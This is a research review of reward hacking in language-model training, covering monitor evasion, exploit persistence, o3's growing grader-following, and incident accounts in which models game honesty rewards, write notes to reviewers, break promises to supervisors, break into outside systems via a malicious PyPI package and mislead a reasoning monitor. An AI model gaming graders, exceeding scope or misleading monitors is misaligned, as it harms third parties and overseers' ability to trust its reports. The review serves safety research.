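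Training Olmo in the environments without documents or hints would show whether the choice of model explains the difference. Adding the documents to the same environments would directly test their effect. Published results may also be unrepresentative. A reader who commented on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding exploits, all of which had failed and gone unpublished. This is only an anecdote, but it agrees with their result.

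### Restraint that depends on context

A model may also keep its restraint in some settings while losing it in others. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. If completion earns 1, a detected violation loses 1, and the monitor detects 30% of violations, then a violation that always completes the task earns 0.7 on average, more than an honest approach that succeeds half the time. Training then favours treating the rule as an obstacle. Separate alignment training might not correct this, because an agent that can tell the two types of training apart can learn to respect the rule in one and break it in the other. The analysis shows which policy earns more reward, but does not establish how often real training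 produces it.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that always follows a rule with one that follows it only where someone would notice a violation. The two agents behave the same way wherever a violation would be noticed, so records of those cases cannot distinguish them. The paper does not claim that trained models must be of the second kind.

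In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, about a quarter of each training step rewarded good answers to questions about the model's rules, including rules against gaming a metric. The rest rewarded exploits in coding environments. The questions did not reduce exploitation in coding. But on the simple written tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, the models with character training still exploited about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training. They had apparently learned that the rules against gaming a metric applied to conversation and not to code. Updates from one type of task may have little effect on another, so this result doesn't require the model to reason about who is watching.

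In AISI's experiments, an Olmo 32B model that had learned to exploit misbehaved less when told it was being evaluated than when told to act ethically. Suspicion of being tested may therefore affect how much such a model misbehaves, but the effect was small, and Golechha and colleagues are not confident in it.

Restraint learned on one task can also carry over to a quite different one, though only partly. Shen trained one model on software repairs with a penalty for every rule violation and another on the same repairs without the penalty. On resource-allocation tasks that neither had seen, the model trained with the penalty broke the rules for profit in 27.4% of runs, compared with 45.2% for the other. The checks in training caught every violation, so the experiment does not test the imperfect monitoring that concerns Baum.

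### After the loophole closes

Developers who discover a loophole usually close it and keep training. Whether the model then stops attempting the exploit depends partly on how common the exploit has become, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails.

After learning the exploit, Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini had an honest success rate of 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for the copy that had not learned it. If those rates applied equally to every problem, only about 18% of groups of 16 attempts would contain an honest success for the model that had learned the exploit, compared with 93% for the copy. Closing the loophole removes the reward for the exploit but leaves the model few honest successes to learn from. This is a prediction about the start of training after the loophole is closed, which Wu and Tang did not test. Recovery could speed up as honest solutions become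 more common.

A penalty gives a stronger signal because an exploit then scores below an ordinary failure. Shen tested a penalty on tasks where a model could do more work by exceeding its limit on requests to an outside service. These violations earned reward by breaking the stated rules, but they are not quite exploits in the usual sense because they produced real work. The original model profited from a violation in 12.5% of runs. Training without a penalty raised the rate to 70.8%, while training with the penalty from the start reduced it to zero in 48 attempts.

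Introducing the penalty later worked less well. When a model had already learned to break the rules, further training with the penalty led to fewer violations than further training without it, but did not remove them all. Similarly, when Denison and colleagues (2024) retrained their model not to exploit the early tasks in the sequence, it edited its reward less often but did not stop completely. Neither experiment tested how long the remaining behavior would last under much longer training.

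A low exploit rate can be temporary, even late in training. In some of AISI's longer runs, the model learned to exploit the problems, its reward fell almost to zero, and it then learned to exploit them again, more robustly than before. Golechha and colleagues could not explain the collapse and suspect that it may be a fault in the training process. The loophole stayed open throughout, so the second rise does not show that the habit would persist if the loophole were closed.

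A simple model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) illustrates why a habit might fade without vanishing. If a violation is never rewarded in some situation, its probability after *n* experiences of that situation is

α / (α + β + *n*)

Here α and β describe what the policy had learned beforehand. Their ratio sets the initial violation rate, and their sum determines how slowly that rate changes with new experience. With α = 9 and β = 1, the rate starts at 90% and falls to 9% after 90 experiences. With α = 900 and β = 100, it also starts at 90% but is still about 83% after the same 90 experiences. The rate never reaches zero in either case, and later rewards for the violation can raise it again.

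Although language models do not update by this formula, it shows how two models with the same exploit rate when a loophole closes could need very different amounts of further training to stop trying the exploit. To find out how entrenched an exploit is, a developer would have to continue training with the loophole closed and count how many times the model still tries it.

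## Records and checkpoints from real training runs

Developers have found reward hacking in training runs meant only to make a model more capable, so it can arise without a planted loophole. But the records of these runs seldom include how often the model hacked at the start, or a control run with the loophole closed. That makes it hard to tell what caused the hacking or how far it would have spread.

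In an early case, the Kevin project (2025) trained language models to write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Training reinforced a weaker model's hacks, plausibly because they still earned reward when the model could not produce correct kernels. The developers then added stricter checks.

This agrees with the theory for tasks a model can't solve honestly, and with Wu and Tang's later experiments that limited the reward for honest solutions. Kevin's developers wanted working kernels, so they had little reason to leave the loopholes open and measure how common the hacks would become.

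### Anthropic's production runs

The most detailed recent account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026 after the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Its earliest case is Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack the company did not detect until late in training. Exploits may have been common for much of that run without anyone noticing, or they may have stayed rare until near the end, in which case even a careful check halfway through would have found few. Anthropic gives no exploit rates that would show which happened.

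#### Three days of lost training

In February 2026, the company noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model had started writing the notes on tasks that didn't. It also piled on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training by returning to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, then changed the environments and resumed training.

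The rollback suggests that a test result can go out of date within days. A tester who examined the earlier checkpoint would have found none of these habits, but the model had them three days later. Most exploit tests would have missed the change anyway, because they count things like edited test files and hard-coded answers, not notes to a reviewer.

The record does not show how rare the behaviour was at the earlier checkpoint or prove that the environments caused it, although they likely did, since the behaviour spread from prompts with a reviewer to prompts without one. To test the cause, the company could have trained two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the original environments and one with the repaired ones. Several copies of each would have been better, because Wong and colleagues found that the random seed alone could determine whether an exploit took over. A developer in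 the middle of an expensive run has little reason to pay for this extra training.

#### A month's freeze

By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors reviewed the environments, but a person had to decide each flagged case, and staff could not fix problems as quickly as they appeared. In April, the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs.

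That figure is a share of environments, so it isn't an exploit rate. The flags covered broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking. A task can teach a model to cheat if cheating is the only way to pass, but not if no attempt can pass. Anthropic does not say how many flagged environments were of each kind, how often the model trained on them, or how often it cheated during that training. It does say that environments where cheating is possible, or is the only way to pass, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

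Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correctly flagged loopholes as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would make later exploits harder to find by reading transcripts.

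#### Training on flawed environments deliberately

Anthropic also trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model was more willing than before this training to take harmful actions to get a high score, including attacking simulated outside systems.

The company suspects that the flaws it failed to remove from ordinary training contributed to the real break-ins, and that its quality control may have prevented worse ones. It also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

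### Break-ins that the audit did not predict

Anthropic later published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model had to find a hidden flag. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

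Attacking an outsider to get a flag resembles the out-of-scope shortcuts that AISI counts as cheating, although these prompts did not define the scope. Anthropic describes the misconduct as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5 kept stating that the internet it had reached was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

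The company's pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audit had never included a cybersecurity exercise that was impossible to solve within the exercise's scope and that contained some signs it was simulated and others that it was real.

#### Rare overall and common in one setting

The company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500 across several models. The company then recreated the situation in a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts.

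The two rates are compatible, because presumably few of the 141,000 runs combined an open connection with a task that the model could not solve as intended. Running more of the same tests would have helped little. At a rate of one in 23,500, 3,000 more runs would have had only a 12% chance of producing another case. A single exercise with both features would have revealed the problem almost immediately.

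This is strong evidence that a low rate on one set of tests may not carry over to a new situation. But the incidents occurred while the company was testing models with fixed weights, so they are not evidence that training raises a low rate.

The audit also shows the risk of relying on a model's own account. The company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It now considers that claim too strong. New monitors that read a model's reasoning caught the other incidents the company tested them on but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An exploit rate based on similar monitors could be too low for the same reason.

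#### Looking for the cause in training

The company searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common over training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding them. This weakens one possible link between flawed environments and the break-ins, though those environments may still have made the models more reckless.

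In the same simulation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of attempts. The models differ in many ways, so the drop from 80% has many possible explanations. Anthropic has better evidence for one of them, the addition of more alignment environments to reinforcement learning. When it added them, biased reasoning fell on an evaluation that the training had not included.

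### How o3 came to follow its grader

Exploit rates can stay the same while a model's reasons for behaving well change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for such a change in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 taken during capability training, before any safety training. They measured how much the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward, which they call reward-seeking.

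Their method changes the model's beliefs and observes what happens:

1. The researchers choose two coding styles that are equally good, such as single and double quotation marks.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 artificial documents, including news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style. It writes a matching set in which another authority, such as users, prefers the other style.
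3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each style appears.

The documents need to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences because a model told only that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that users like them too. The researchers saw models make this kind of inference in early experiments with a single authority.

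The result is a gap in log-odds. If *R*₁ is the rate of a style when the grader prefers it and *R*₂ is its rate when the grader prefers the alternative, the gap is

ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂))

with the other authority wanting the opposite each time. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues did this at four checkpoints, with three pairs of styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps in the other three pairings changed much less, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to documents about any authority.

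The gap grew most clearly on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. On an evaluation based on moral dilemmas and another based on ordinary programming exercises, it grew in some pairings but not clearly in others.

#### Promises to a supervisor

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these two priorities.

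| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before the fine-tuning, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion changed little. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made the model far more honest. One reading is that o3 had already learned to assume that graders reward finished tasks.

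The honest version broke the promise 9% of the time. Another version of the same checkpoint, given different documents about the grader, broke it almost ten times as often. For a tester who examined only the honest version, the low rate would have been a poor guide to how the model behaved once it expected a different reward.

#### Evidence about the cause

The o3 checkpoints show a rise during reinforcement learning in one run of one model family. Later checkpoints are also more capable and reason for longer, and either difference could help them recall the documents. The researchers examined these and other explanations and concluded that none accounted for the rise. Even so, comparing checkpoints can't distinguish the effect of rewarding exploits from that of ordinary training in which satisfying the grader meant doing the task.

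The cause is clearer in a comparison of two models before and after Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. In GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap in the grader's favour on one coding style rose from 33 percentage points to 86. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the Kimi model absorbed the training less strongly. The documents never mentioned the exploits that the models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had acquired a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

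This may be compatible with Yudelson and Ivanov's conclusion that the same two base models learned only a mild preference for exploits. A model loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good coding styles, so even a mild preference could determine which one it picks. The same preference might be too weak to make a model search its environment for a file that computes its score.

#### Restraint from a reward-seeking model

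Reward seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that skips difficult tests out of learned habit, without ever reasoning about reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a reward-seeking model that sees it could hard-code the answers to some tests but refrains because a grader would probably catch it.

Such a model could have an exploit rate near zero and a large grader gap. It would avoid the exploit because it expects the grader not to reward it, and training with an open loophole would prove that expectation wrong. It might therefore take up the exploit faster than a model that avoids cheating for other reasons. Researchers could test this by training models with the same starting exploit rate but different grader gaps on the same loophole.

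The researchers also suggest using the gap as an early warning during training, since a sudden rise might mean that the grader has started rewarding something its developers did not intend. They have not yet shown that this can detect an exploit.

### Why Olmo 3 might differ

The shift towards the grader seen in o3 did not appear when vigji tested Olmo 3. The two models' training runs differ in several ways that could explain this.

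One difference between the runs is the amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's run was probably much larger, and reward-seeking might appear only after a great deal of training. Another difference is the training that came before reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* (2026) compared the model's checkpoints and found that preference training had a large effect on a related behaviour, remarking on being tested. These remarks were rare during pretraining, rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference optimisation and rose again with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

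About three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often Olmo mentioned that it was being tested, in a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter versions that differed only in that extra training. This does not contradict the failed replication, because a model can recognise a test, or reason about its grader, without doing what the grader rewards.

The method could also be responsible. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model may only reflect a poor set-up. Models sometimes fail to use the planted information during a task even when they can recall it if asked directly. vigji did the work during a training course and used adapters, which are small sets of added weights, while OpenAI retrained all the weights of the o3 checkpoints. Adapters alone are unlikely to explain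 the result, because the GPT-OSS experiments also used them and found large gaps.

A positive control would help separate these explanations. AISI has already trained Olmo 3 models that learned to exploit coding problems. If the same documents and adapters revealed a large grader gap in those models, the lack of an effect after ordinary RLVR would be much more convincing. If they revealed none, the method probably does not work well on Olmo.

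Until someone runs such a test, the two results support only the conclusion that capability training can make a model follow its grader more closely. There is no good reason to assume that it always does.

### What developers choose to publish

Developers mostly describe exploits that they caught, so the public record is a poor basis for estimating how often rare exploits grow. Suppose a company trains 100 models in environments with loopholes, and exploits become common in five of the runs. If the company notices three of those and publishes them, every published case shows an exploit growing, even though exploits stayed rare in the other 95 runs. The record also omits the two unnoticed cases, so it could lead readers to either overestimate or underestimate how often exploits grow.

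Published cases also tend to lack the numbers needed to compare them with experiments. Anthropic gives no exploit rates for Sonnet 3.7 or Mythos Preview, before or after the behaviour appeared, and does not report how often the models solved the tasks honestly. Readers cannot tell from its accounts whether a lower starting exploit rate would have delayed or prevented the problem.

When a company rolls back a run or fixes an environment, nobody learns how common the exploit would have become. Some current public models may have low exploit rates partly because of such repairs. If so, a successor would match those low rates only if its developer checked its environments as carefully. Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce in training as models advance.

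A few developers have released measurements taken during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence that attention to the grader was helping the model earn reward, although some of that reward may have come from honest work.

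Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Applied to a run like Mythos Preview's, it might help researchers tell whether an exploit spread because it earned reward directly or because it accompanied successful work.

Developers could fill part of the gap without new training. After a rollback, a company that still has both the abandoned checkpoint and the one it returned to could run them on the same few thousand tasks and publish each one's exploit rate, honest success rate and number of rollouts. The comparison would show how much the exploit rate rose in the days of training between the two checkpoints.
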